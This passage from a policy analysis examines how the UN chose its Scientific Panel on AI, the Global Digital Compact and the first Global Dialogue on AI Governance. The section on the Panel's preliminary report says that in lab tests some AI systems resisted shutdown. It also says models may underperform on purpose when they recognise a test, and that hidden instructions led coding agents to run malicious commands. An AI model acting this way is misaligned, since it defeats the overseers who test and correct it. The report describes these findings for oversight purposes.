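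The label could have affected the internet organisations' representation. Gill had been talking about preparations for a Digital Cooperation Forum, a new body that Guterres wanted. It might have competed with the Internet Governance Forum, where these organisations had long had their own place. If the new forum had only three groups of participants, they would presumably have had to share civil society's seats.

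The Internet Governance Project, a group of academics, thought the alarm was overdone. It pointed out that many sociologists count everyone outside government as civil society. More importantly, it argued, the UN has no authority over internet addresses, standards or traffic routing, so its categories "do not matter all that much". The Compact has not changed this. According to BTW Media's *The Global Digital Compact's Internet Governance Vocabulary*, the final text gives the UN no task concerning the registries or the addresses they hand out. But the group was judging the effect on how the internet runs. Within the UN, a separate category can bring a separate invitation and speaking slot, which are worth some effort for an organisation whose work depends on states leaving it alone.

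The UN replied indirectly, through Gill's remarks on the October 2023 panel, which he shared with Paul Wilson of APNIC, one of the three who had protested. Gill defended the consultation as open and inclusive and said the Compact was a chance to take the multistakeholder approach into new areas. He also compared the doubts about the process to the "lethargy" and "resistance" of a body that someone is pushing to grow.

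The first draft of the Global Digital Compact, in 2024, conceded that the technical community was a separate stakeholder. ICANN listed this as one of three gains, along with the omission of the Digital Cooperation Forum and the draft's support for the Internet Governance Forum. In a statement published by CIRA, which runs Canada's .ca domain, several internet organisations welcomed the next draft for reducing the duplication of forums. The adopted Compact keeps the separate category both in its passage on internet governance and in paragraph 66, where states invite "the technical community and civil society groups", among others, to endorse the Compact (quoted in *Global Digital Compact Endorsement*, Oluoch and Trepykhalin, 2024).

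ICANN had worked for this by briefing diplomats in New York and Geneva and holding webinars after each of the first four versions of the Compact, so that its members could alert their own governments. It also compared the drafts closely, and welcomed a change from "governance of the Internet" to "Internet governance" in the third revision. Few AI organisations could have done the same, since half of those in the institute's survey had not heard of the Compact a year earlier.

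The request was also easy to grant, since a government gives up nothing by listing one more group. Dropping the forum was a bigger change because the Secretary-General had proposed it, but the internet bodies were not solely responsible. The United States, for example, opposed new UN bodies in general.

Despite these gains, more than 30 engineers and internet pioneers, including Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee, wrote to Guterres and Gill in July 2024 that parts of the draft could lead to more centralised control of the internet. They also complained that people outside government had only weak ways to take part. Some civil society groups disagreed. IT for Change's *Global Digital Justice Forum's rejoinder to the Open Letter by Tech Leaders* accepts that the technical community should be involved but disputes the fear of a government takeover. David Kaye, a former UN expert on freedom of expression,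 told Lynch that Gill probably did not want to undo the way the internet works, but that moving decisions to the UN would naturally move them towards states.

After the Compact was adopted, Markovski urged the internet organisations to offer their experts to governments as members of national delegations in the next UN review, or at least to help write national positions. Gill had given similar advice in Kyoto a year earlier. This advice suits engineers whose governments already consult them but is of little use to researchers whose governments see them as critics.

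## Choosing the 40 members of the Scientific Panel on AI

States got the idea for the Scientific Panel from the 2023 advisory body. The Secretary-General had chosen that body's 39 members without a vote. He had less freedom in choosing the Panel's members, because states wrote the selection rules and left the final decision to the General Assembly.

### The rules and the open call

UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets the rules for choosing the panel's members. States asked the Secretary-General to publish criteria, invite applications and recommend 40 people. He was to choose them for their outstanding expertise in AI and related fields and interdisciplinary perspective, while balancing regions and genders. No more than two members could have the same nationality or affiliation, and UN employees could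 not serve.

The Secretary-General also had to give "due consideration to nominations from Member States". A university or an AI safety group can encourage someone to apply, but only governments can make nominations that he must consider.

Applications opened on 25 September 2025 and closed on 31 October. Candidates had to send a form and a CV of up to three pages, in English, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*. The very broad list of fields included "reliability, safety & alignment" (alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), but also robotics, agriculture, neuroscience and international law.

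Members are unpaid, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the Panel's co-chairs, said in June 2026 that most of them had two or three meetings a week (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). A professor with a secure salary can probably do this unpaid work more easily than a researcher who lives on short-term grants.

Candidates also had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep these disclosures up to date. The resolution does not require the UN to publish them.

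### From 2,600 applications to one list

Three UN bodies reviewed the applications: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Guterres called this an "independent review" in *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. That overstates the reviewers' independence from him, since the digital office belongs to his own Secretariat and its head, Amandeep Gill, now coordinates the Panel's staff. Guterres told reporters when he submitted his list of 40 on 4 February 2026 that all three bodies also supply some of those staff (*Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*).

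The UN has published the selection criteria, the names of the 40 members, and the number of applications (more than 2,600, from more than 140 countries). Its accounts don't give the scores, the weight of each criterion, the reviewers' names, a shortlist, or which members had a government's nomination. According to the UN's FAQ, reviewers assessed every candidate's expertise, and selectors considered balance and state nominations when choosing the 40. The UN doesn't explain how much expertise the selectors would give up for better balance. A rejected applicant therefore can't tell whether she lacked expertise, came from a country with stronger candidates, or needed a nomination.

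There were 2,600 applications for the 40 places, an acceptance rate of about 1.5%, but the rate varied by country. On average, about 19 people applied per country, and the members have 37 nationalities. A country with 19 applicants and one member had a rate of about 5%, while more than 100 countries had applicants but no members. The limit of two members per nationality lowered the maximum rate for countries with many applicants. For example, if 260 Americans applied (a hypothetical figure), at most 0.8% of them could be selected.

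Gender balance can have a similar effect. The Panel has 19 women and 21 men. If a third of the applicants were women, which is also a guess, a woman had a 2.2% chance of being selected and a man 1.2%.

State nominations also affect an applicant's chances of selection, but nobody outside the UN can estimate by how much. Two well-placed official nominees could fill both places open to their country. That would exclude a compatriot who had criticised the government's AI policy, even if she was the better scientist.

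### Who the members are

The United Nations' *Panel Members* gives each person's nationality and a short profile. Sorted into the UN's five regional groups, the 40 members are:

| Regional group | Members | Nationalities |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 15 | Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada, Finland, France, Germany (2), Israel, Italy, Spain, Türkiye, United Kingdom, United States (2) |
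| Asia-Pacific | 10 | China (2), India, Iran, Japan, Pakistan, Philippines, Republic of Korea, Singapore, United Arab Emirates |
| Africa | 8 | Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Egypt, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa, Uganda |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Saint Kitts and Nevis |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | Latvia, Poland, Russia |

The Western group is still well ahead, with 38% of the seats for about 30 of the UN's 193 members. Nationality also doesn't show where people work. Only two members are listed as American, but at least seven work mainly in the United States, including the members from Iran, Latvia, Senegal, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. Princeton employs two of them, the most the rules allow. Four of the eight Africans work at universities in Europe or North America. They may know conditions in their home countries very well, but the Panel depends more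 on rich countries' universities than the table suggests.

Of the 40 members, 26 have their main job at a university or academic institute and seven at a company: Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce, the Russian bank Sberbank, the Spanish firm Multiverse Computing, and CoastGIS, whose chief executive is the member from Cabo Verde. No member comes from OpenAI or Anthropic. Three members work for public or state-backed research organisations, one works for a global health non-profit, and one, Maria Ressa, is a journalist. The profiles of the other two list no employer.

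The UN also counts the "technical community" among the members' backgrounds, but no member's profile mentions ICANN, an internet registry or a standards body. The UN seems to be using the label for engineers in general, which the internet organisations might not like.

About three quarters of the members are computer scientists or AI engineers. Several of them study how people use computers, or apply AI to health, climate or physics. The others include a philosopher, a physician, a specialist in children's rights and a former chief economist of Singapore's investment fund GIC.

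Judging by the UN's profiles and the members' best-known work, only Bengio clearly works mainly on AI safety. This count includes members whose recent publications are mostly about preventing severe harm from advanced AI, such as loss of control or catastrophic misuse. A looser rule could raise the total to three by including Maximilian Nickel, who leads alignment research at Meta but became known for work on how computers represent knowledge, and Qinghua Lu of Australia's national research agency, who contributes to safety efforts but works more broadly on responsible AI. If the count covered whole careers, the total would probably be zero, because Bengio spent most of his on neural networks.

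### The vote and the American objection

The General Assembly would probably have appointed the Panel without a vote on 12 February if the United States had not asked for one. The American delegate called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She also said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained of "the non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the members, as Newsday reports.

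The list passed by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. Of the 193 members, 72 did not vote. Under a consensus rule like the one in the weapons talks, the United States alone could have blocked the appointment.

States voted on the whole list, so none could reject individual candidates. Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because of Russia's nominee, who it said helped manage a leading state-owned bank and might have a conflict of interest. The United Kingdom asked the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

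The UN's reply to the American complaint about overreach is convincing. Its FAQ explains that the Panel cannot set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy, and that no UN body approves its findings. But the United States was right that the selection lacked transparency. Guterres repeated that three bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, and his spokesman praised the members' "amazing brainpower" the next day, according to the United Nations' *Daily Press Briefing by the Office of the Spokesperson for the Secretary-General*. Neither explained how the reviewers had chosen among qualified candidates.

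### What the Panel wrote about losing control of AI

On 3 March the members elected Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, as the resolution requires. In the roughly four months before the Geneva meeting, the members formed seven working groups, met in Madrid in April and held more than 60 online meetings. They released the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

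The Panel devoted a good part of its report to safeguards and loss of control. It wrote that reliable methods for keeping control over highly autonomous AI systems "are lacking", and that science cannot guarantee that AI agents, which plan and act towards a goal with little supervision, will follow their instructions. In laboratory tests, some AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

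Testing may not reveal such behaviour because, as the Panel explains, some models can recognise that they are in a test. A model that can also deceive could do badly on purpose when testers check for dangerous abilities, either because someone told it to or by its own choice, and so look safer than it is. This is also a problem for a government that wants to require models to pass a test before release.

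Governments also know less than the companies do. Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, set their own limits for acceptable risk and mostly choose which results to share with officials. The Panel concluded that without independent testing of the kind that medicines and aircraft undergo, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, other people can remove the model's safeguards, and the company can't take the weights back. Closed models give developers the most control over misuse, but the Panel judged even that control "currently insufficient". Attackers can also make AI agents act against their users. In one set of tests, testers hid instructions in documents and code that AI coding agents read, and the agents ran malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.

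The Panel noted that having a person supervise the end of a process, or every step, does not automatically improve the result. It wanted people to focus on tasks that are uncertain, depend heavily on context or need ethical judgement. It also wanted regulators to be able to measure oversight, with clear expectations about who can intervene and whether they can reverse an action.

The Panel cannot prescribe policy under its mandate, so it did not call for a pause in development or for licences. But it came close to giving advice when it wrote that AI agents are a change that "demands action", that shared international standards could prevent a "race to the bottom", and that the UN was a promising host for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists.

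### Balance or specialised knowledge

People who want more safety specialists on the Panel can argue that the evidence is technical and easy to misread. If a model resists shutdown in a laboratory, it may be pursuing a goal of its own, or its instructions may have been contradictory. Telling these apart takes detailed knowledge of how the researchers set up the test. The Panel's 40 members are split into seven working groups, about six people each if divided evenly, and the group that deals with loss of control also covers cyber security and the environment.

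The preliminary report gives this argument some support. In one passage, the Panel cites only a 2015 theoretical paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, for its claim that reliable control methods are lacking. The claim may well be right, but a paper older than today's language models can't show which methods exist in 2026. A panel with more specialists would probably have cited newer tests, as the Panel did in its passage on models that recognise when they are being tested.

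For its points about company-run safety tests, alignment and the risk of waiting too long for evidence, the Panel also cites a more specialised source, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). More than 100 experts contributed to that report, which countries at the Bletchley summit had commissioned. The writers controlled the content, while 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative to an advisory panel. Bengio chaired the report, so the UN Panel's agreement with it on these points is not fully independent confirmation.

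The limit of two members per nationality makes the panel's shortage of safety researchers hard to fix. Many of the best-known safety researchers are American, but both American members work in other fields, one in AI for scientific discovery and the other in language and computing. The Secretary-General could not have added an American safety researcher without dropping one of those two.

The best argument for balance is that a scientific body serving 193 governments needs their trust as well as good science. Many countries already depend on AI systems they did not build and cannot inspect. If most of the scientists assessing the risks came from two or three rich countries, or from a small field whose members know each other, other governments would have an easy excuse to ignore their findings. Also, the Panel's job is to weigh existing research, which a good computer scientist can do outside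 her own speciality.

A varied panel may also notice dangers that specialists miss. The preliminary report describes how machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". It also reports that AI models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data than in English. People who test models only in English would not find this weakness in the safeguards.

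Ressa admitted to the General Assembly that governments would be getting "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people had to agree and the most disputed findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation. Safety groups' strongest warnings will tend to be left out, but these groups benefit from having scientists from China, Russia, the United States and 34 other countries put their names to the findings that remain.

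Loss of control has a prominent place in the Panel's work, so choosing members for balance seems so far to have reduced the depth somewhat without excluding the subject. But much of that prominence may be due to Bengio, and the rules do not guarantee that a future panel will include anyone like him. The Panel can also bring in outside specialists to add depth without replacing members.

### How outside experts can reach the Panel

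The resolution allows the Panel to "consult informally with external experts", which leaves the members to decide whom to consult and how. Bengio told the Assembly in June that the members might set up a mechanism for consulting experts and stakeholders. The preliminary report promises wider consultation but gives no procedure or dates. Until a procedure exists, experts who know a member have an advantage.

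Publishing is more dependable because the Panel synthesises existing research, so a group can reach it without accreditation, a visa or any government's approval. One chart in the preliminary report uses a measure of how long a software task an AI agent can complete on its own, developed by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. The Panel also cites the Centre for the Governance of AI on the risks of releasing powerful models openly. These citations are clearer evidence of outside work than most UN processes leave, though they do not show that governments acted on it. Publishing also has barriers. The Panel warned that the evidence on AI's effects comes mainly from rich, English-speaking settings.

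Outside experts could also try to influence what the Panel studies next. The Panel can issue thematic briefs between annual reports, and the Center on International Cooperation reported in November that the Panel had begun to do so. The planned subjects named in July include the environment, child safety, financial markets and the effectiveness of governance tools. Loss of control over AI is not among them, although the list is open. The Panel said it was ready to take on tasks from member states, so a safety group that wants a brief on loss of control could ask a friendly government to request one.

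Money and staff are less visible routes of access. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder, supported the secretariat. Three people from the United Nations University helped draft and edit the text. They answer to the Panel on the text's content, to protect the Panel's independence, but people who prepare a draft usually have some say in what it emphasises.

The next chance of a seat comes when the present terms end on 11 February 2029, if states keep the Panel going that long.

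### No set route into the negotiations

Under the resolution, the Panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue and can brief the General Assembly up to twice a year. States do not have to respond to its findings or use them in negotiations. The lack of such a duty matters more in 2027, when governments are due to agree on their "common understandings" about AI. The resolution instructs the Dialogue's co-chairs to draw on earlier summaries and stakeholders' contributions for this, but that instruction does not mention the Panel.

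Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science minister, and Rebecca Finlay, head of the non-profit Partnership on AI, led the Geneva discussion on safe AI. They ask for a formal channel into the negotiations before the second Dialogue in May 2027. Finlay and her co-author complain that scientists and diplomats are working separately, "with no structured way to talk to one another".

The complaint is right on its most important point, that diplomats can agree on priorities without ever explaining why they set a finding aside. But it is slightly exaggerated. Delegates could question the co-chairs directly at the June briefing, and the UN expected more than 30 Panel members in Geneva. Still, a government speaking for itself at the briefing had three minutes, and nobody was negotiating a text.

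The Center on International Cooperation is less worried, and argues that the new co-chairs can use the Panel's work as a "scientific compass" for their consultations. The resolution doesn't prevent this, and the co-chairs could invite Panel members to each round or ask for a short brief before governments discuss a subject. But this depends on the co-chairs, who are both ambassadors, choosing to do it and on other governments not objecting.

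The AI Panel doesn't need governments to approve its text. If a formal channel made its findings an official basis for negotiation, states would have more reason to ask for a say in the wording, and the United States already objects to the Panel's existence. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, which makes it harder for them to disown but also lets them weaken it. Requiring the AI Panel's co-chairs to answer each main finding in writing, without any power to change it, would avoid most of this risk.

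If the Panel presents its first comprehensive report only at the Dialogue on 3–4 May 2027, governments may already have settled much of what they are willing to agree on. A brief published early in 2027 would have a better chance of affecting the text.

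## The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The Scientific Panel presented its preliminary report in Geneva on 6 July 2026, the first day of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Before the meeting, the UN had asked governments, organisations and individuals what they wanted from it and published their answers online. In September, the two ambassadors who ran the process published a summary. Anyone can therefore compare the answers with the summary, although the comparison proves less than it seems to.

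### The consultation

The co-chairs were Egriselda López of El Salvador, who also chairs the UN's cyber security talks, and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. Regional, thematic and online consultations began in January 2026, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from ITU, the UN's telecommunication agency. By that count they lasted six months, but the United Nations mentions eight, presumably because it includes some earlier preparation. The co-chairs also consulted governments separately, according to IISD's *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

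On 18 March the co-chairs wrote to stakeholders asking for their priorities and proposals, according to South Centre's *Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). Respondents filled in a form. After some questions about who they were, it asked them to choose up to four priorities from the seven themes in resolution 79/325:

- AI that is safe, secure and trustworthy
- capacity-building for AI
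- AI's social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications
- interoperability, or making different countries' rules work together
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software and openly available data and AI models

The rest of the form consisted of ten open questions, each with a 300-word limit. CCIA (2026), an American trade association for technology companies, published the questions with its answers. About half of the questions were about the Dialogue itself, such as what would make it a success, what format it should have and which existing initiatives it should build on. In an article for the Global Network Initiative, two researchers from Digital Futures Lab praised the UN for asking these questions and not taking the Dialogue's usefulness for granted.

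The word limit made the form quick to fill in and suited groups with a simple demand, but it was less suitable for technical arguments. In 300 words, a researcher can ask for independent testing of AI models but has little room to explain how the tests work, when they fail and who should run them.

The limit also reduced the amount of reading for those who reviewed the submissions. A complete response could have up to 3,000 words, so the 1,532 submissions could have totalled about 4.6 million words. One person reading 250 words a minute, 40 hours a week, would need nearly eight weeks to read that much. The UN gives 30 April as the closing date, less than ten weeks before the meeting. It seems to have extended the deadline or accepted late answers, since *Dr Paula Westenberger's response to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Westenberger, 2026) gives 7 May as its submission date.

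### Who answered, and what they ranked first

The consultation drew about six times as many responses as the UN's previous exercise on AI, in which the High-level Advisory Body received just over 250 written submissions in 2023 and 2024. More than half of the new responses came from Asia and Africa, according to the Global Network Initiative article, and civil society was the largest group. Individuals could also respond. Westenberger, a law lecturer, and Bryson both did so as independent academics. In *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation*, Bryson (2026) asked the Dialogue to treat AI as a product whose makers are legally liable. She also asked for "no nonsense" about AI itself being an existential threat, a position few AI safety groups would have shared.

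ITU published the main results on the day the Dialogue opened. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranked high, as did the social and economic implications of AI. In more than 500 submissions, about a third of the total, respondents asked for the process to continue after July. This is weak evidence of wider demand, because people who think a process is pointless rarely make submissions to it.

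ITU's release gives no percentages, so the rankings don't show how large the differences in support were. The form did not ask respondents to rank the themes, so each group's top theme was presumably the one ticked by the most members. Respondents could tick four themes each, so most could choose both safety and capacity-building. Support for both themes might therefore have been nearly the same among governments and companies, even though their top themes differed.

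The submissions were not all independent of each other either. The Global Digital Justice Forum is a coalition that campaigns for digital justice in developing countries. Its submission, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), repeats several requests from a joint letter that one of the Forum's allies had signed three weeks earlier, some of them almost word for word. Campaigners have good reasons to do this, but it means that counting the submissions that make a point can overstate how many people thought of it independently.

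### The themes came before most of the answers

The co-chairs circulated the United Nations' *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue* (2026) on 1 April, two weeks after their letter and a month before the deadline. The note combined the seven themes into four "clusters", each with its own discussion in Geneva. It grouped open-source software with capacity-building, interoperability with safety, and transparency and oversight with human rights. The social and economic implications of AI formed the fourth cluster.

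The final programme kept the same four clusters but changed two of their subtitles. The safety cluster's subtitle, for example, changed from "responsible and interoperable approaches" to "interoperability and compatibility of approaches". Both new subtitles were closer to the wording of the resolution that states had already adopted, so it is more likely that governments asked for the changes than that the co-chairs took them from the submissions.

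Some respondents had proposed grouping the themes differently. CCIA wanted three groups, with human rights and oversight placed under AI safety, and interoperability in a group of its own. MAP-AI, a project to widen participation in AI governance, suggested three different groups in the stakeholder consultation. Neither proposal changed the structure.

According to the draft note, earlier meetings with states and stakeholders informed it, and according to the UN's FAQ, the clusters were based on feedback from member states. People who spoke to the co-chairs between January and March could therefore have affected the themes. Those who relied on the form were mostly too late for that, but they could still affect the questions and speakers within each theme.

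### Choosing who came and who led

Registration, which closed on 25 June, was not open to individuals "acting solely in a personal capacity", according to CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. ITU says journalists also needed an organisation. The rule makes an organisation answerable to the UN for each participant. It probably made little difference to university staff like Westenberger, who could ask their employer for a letter, but it was a bigger obstacle for independent AI researchers, who had to watch the meeting on the UN's web channel.

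The co-chairs also chose the government and stakeholder co-leads of the four thematic discussions. They asked for candidates on 13 May and announced their choices on 8 June. The letter with the results (United Nations, 2026) reports 366 expressions of interest from almost 200 people and organisations, so many must have applied for more than one theme.

| Theme | Government co-lead | Stakeholder co-lead |
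|---|---|---|
| AI opportunities and implications | Mark-Alexandre Doumba, minister, Gabon | Rashid Khan, co-founder of the company Yellow.ai |
| Bridging AI divides | Dominic Alexander Smith, minister, Trinidad and Tobago | Jovan Kurbalija, head of DiploFoundation |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Paula Bogantes Zamora, minister, Costa Rica | Rebecca Finlay, head of Partnership on AI |
| Human rights, transparency and oversight | Óscar López Águeda, minister, Spain | Linda Bonyo, head of Lawyers Hub Africa |

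The co-chairs said they had considered expertise, seniority, geography, gender and the mix of stakeholders. As with the Scientific Panel, they published the criteria and the names of the eight people selected, but did not explain why they chose them over the other applicants. There were places for only about 4% of applicants. None of the four stakeholders runs an AI safety group.

The co-leads opened their sessions, helped settle the programme and helped record the main points and possible next steps. A stakeholder who was a co-lead could therefore affect which questions people discussed and what the co-chairs heard about the answers. Everyone else who wanted to speak had to sign up, governments through the UN's own system and stakeholders through an online form.

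Participants had little time to speak. The draft programme allotted two hours to each of the four thematic discussions, starting with introductions and a panel. If these took half the time and each later speaker had three minutes, 20 people could speak from the floor in each discussion, or 80 in total. More than 1,000 stakeholder organisations and 163 national delegations attended. The discussions also ran in pairs, and the draft scheduled the one on safety at the same time as the one on human rights, so an organisation with one delegate had to choose between them.

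Fifty-nine side events added about 100 speakers and moderators. One of their three main strands covered AI safety, cyber security, standards and parliamentary oversight, so technical experts had more room there than in the main sessions. But the draft programme scheduled side events during the lunch break, when ministers have other commitments, so experts were more likely to meet people already interested in the subject.

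The day after the Dialogue, civil society groups, universities and UN bodies held their own meeting at the UN's Geneva headquarters. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) reports 180 participants, 19 of them from governments. Both co-chairs took part in a discussion there, which gave people who had not got to speak during the Dialogue another chance to be heard before the co-chairs wrote their summary.

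### How many people attended

Published participant counts range from about 2,000 to more than 4,200. The United Nations gives a figure of over 3,000, as does CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*.

The highest figure, more than 4,200 participants, comes from EJIL: Talk!, which links to the UN's FAQ page as its source. That page now says over 3,000. It also mentions an appointment made on the day the article was published, so the UN has edited it since then. The most likely explanation is that the UN first gave an early count, perhaps of registrations, and later replaced it with the number who came. FES's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), an event page from a German political foundation, gives a figure of around 4,000 people from more than 170 countries, which may come from the same early count.

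The low figures probably don't count the same people as the UN's. *Governing AI Together* mentions some 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, but it is describing the "process". It may mean the consultations, since the number of countries is far below the 163 that sent delegations. Hickok, Kakkar and Pielemeier (2026), in *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas*, write of over 2,000 "regional and sectoral stakeholders". If they left out government delegates, their figure is consistent with the UN's, since another 1,000 people would be about six for each of the 163 delegations.

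None of these sources explains how it counted attendees, so we can only guess which figure for Geneva is most accurate. It is probably the UN's current one, because the organisers had the entry records and corrected the number downwards, against their own interest.

Digital Futures Lab researchers say the United States stayed outside the Dialogue or on its edges. That mattered more than a difference of a thousand participants would have, because many of the companies that build the most advanced AI systems are American, and any rules on testing those systems would depend heavily on the US government.

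### Three meanings of "safe"

Most groups outside government put "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" first, but three of the organisations that chose it had very different aims from one another.

CCIA regards safety as a condition for selling AI, since people use systems they trust. It wrote that companies had already invested heavily in good practice. It wanted national rules to focus on the riskiest uses and follow voluntary international standards. It asked the co-chairs for a summary with examples of successful AI adoption, and opposed any attempt to create "binding frameworks or negotiated outcomes".

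The Global Digital Justice Forum wrote that the voluntary approach had failed. It wanted compulsory risk assessments before companies release high-risk systems, audits afterwards, and a "precautionary approach", under which developers would have to deal with a serious risk before the evidence is complete. It also asked for public money to build AI research centres in developing countries.

The third is the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank that resembles an AI safety group but works on neurotechnology and climate intervention as well as advanced AI. Its *Submission to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* is about how much AI systems do without human control. CFG proposed measuring the "autonomy gap", the difference between the autonomy a law allows a system and the autonomy it has in use. Suppose a law requires a doctor to make every diagnosis, but the doctor approves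 whatever the software suggests. The system then has more autonomy than the law allows, and a regulator who reads only the law will not notice.

| | CCIA | Global Digital Justice Forum | CFG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other priorities chosen | Capacity-building, implications of AI, interoperability | Capacity-building, implications of AI, human rights | Interoperability, human rights, transparency and oversight |
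| Main request on safety | Voluntary standards | Compulsory assessments and audits | Common methods for auditing AI systems |
| View of company commitments | A good basis | Have failed | Not enough |
| What the Dialogue should lead to | Shared good practice | Binding public accountability | An expert group, reports to UN agencies and a public register, all before May 2027 |

CFG's submission has the most technical detail of the three. CFG suggested linking government AI safety institutes' tests of advanced models to UN reporting, and building tamper-evident monitoring into AI chips so that neutral inspectors could check how developers train their models. It also asked for a link to the UN's disarmament office, a difficult request for a forum that has no mandate on military AI.

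The Future of Life Institute, which is clearly an AI safety group, wrote its *AI Fact Sheet for the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) for the delegations instead of the co-chairs. On 26 June, ten days before the meeting, it sent them recent facts about AI capabilities, arranged under the four clusters. A delegate preparing a speech on safety could copy from the fact sheet directly, and the institute's name would not appear in the record. This makes the fact sheet's influence hard to assess, but may well have made it more useful to busy diplomats.

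### What the co-chairs saw as common ground

The summary of September 2026 lists four areas of "emerging convergence". UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page from the UN's digital technology office, gives the full wording. In brief:

1. AI holds great promise, provided that its opportunities "are weighed against its risks" and that countries build capacity and do not merely gain access.
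2. Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still decide which countries can benefit, so investment and cooperation are essential.
3. Human rights, and especially the protection of children, must be considered throughout the life of an AI system.
4. Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place for governments and stakeholders to work on common approaches.

Capacity-building, governments' first choice, takes up the whole second point and part of the first. Other groups' first choice has no point of its own, and none of the four points contains the word "safe" or "safety". Interoperability, in the fourth point, is all that remains of the cluster on safe AI and interoperability. Transparency, accountability and human oversight, which were in the title of another cluster, are also missing.

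The mismatch alone doesn't show that the co-chairs listened to governments and ignored everyone else, though they may have. People used the form to say what they thought was urgent, whereas the co-chairs were looking for what people agreed on. CCIA and the Global Digital Justice Forum, for example, both consider safety a priority but disagree about nearly everything it requires. A priority that divides participants belongs in the summary's account of the discussion, not among its points of agreement.

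The co-chairs were also summarising two days of meetings rather than the 1,532 forms. Governments had their own plenary sessions in Geneva, so their concerns took up more of the time. An EJIL: Talk! analysis of the governments' statements found that universal access to AI was the only recurring theme that could produce commitments. It found very little about where states might address AI as a danger to peace or security.

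Yet disagreement can't fully explain why the co-chairs left safety out of the convergences, because they included human rights. The same EJIL: Talk! article found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statements of Türkiye, Japan, or the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, and concluded that a human rights approach divides governments. If the co-chairs could still state a general principle on human rights, they could have written that AI systems should be safe, which hardly any government would dispute. The UN's FAQ reports that panellists in the "Dialogue of Dialogues", a plenary held before the closing one, stressed transparency, accountability and human oversight, but the co-chairs listed none of these as a convergence either.

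Showing that the drafters ignored the submissions would require knowing what they read and why they left things out. Showing that a submission had influence is just as hard. The best evidence of influence would be an unusual idea that appears in a submission and later in the summary, but not in the resolution or governments' speeches. The four convergences contain none of the distinctive requests in the three submissions, such as those on autonomy gaps, the precautionary approach or a collection of successful uses. CCIA did get a Dialogue without a negotiated outcome, but states had already decided on that in 2025.

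The phrase about capacity and access is the most promising evidence of outside experts' influence. According to Hickok and colleagues, the Scientific Panel had reported that access to AI tools does not bring equal benefits without investment in data, skills and institutions. The co-chairs' first point is much the same. They may have taken it from the Panel, which presented its findings in front of them, though many developing countries had been making the argument for years.

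Some requests also matched announcements in Geneva. The Global Digital Justice Forum had asked the UN to carry out the advisory body's proposal for a capacity-building network, which states had dropped from the Global Digital Compact in 2024. At the Dialogue, Secretary-General António Guterres announced such a network and again called for a global AI fund. He had supported both ideas well before the consultation, so the submission can at most have encouraged him.

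### What 32 organisations asked for in April

Two weeks after the draft note, Global Partners Digital, Access Now, ARTICLE 19 and 29 other organisations wrote to the co-chairs about the rules of the meeting. Most were digital rights, media freedom and community network groups, and none was an AI safety group. Their letter, *Multistakeholder Participation in the United Nations Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), cites a UN resolution or an earlier UN process in support of many of its requests. This let the organisations argue that these were "not novel demands" and that states had already agreed to them. The tactic is sensible because diplomats find it easier to repeat a precedent than to defend a new idea. However, resolutions that promise "meaningful participation" do not specify how much speaking time it requires.

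| Request | What happened |
|---|---|
| Put written contributions online | Granted |
| Help people with few resources to attend | Granted in part, for selected participants from developing countries |
| Appoint a civil society liaison to the co-chairs, who might also help with the summary | Neither the co-chairs' June letter nor the UN's FAQ mentions one, though stakeholders co-led the four themes |
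| Give stakeholders at least half the speaking time, in rotation, and let them and governments answer each other | Not granted, to judge by the programme and by later complaints |
| Publish a report explaining how the UN dealt with contributions and where people disagreed | ITU published the main rankings, but participants still could not tell what their input had changed |

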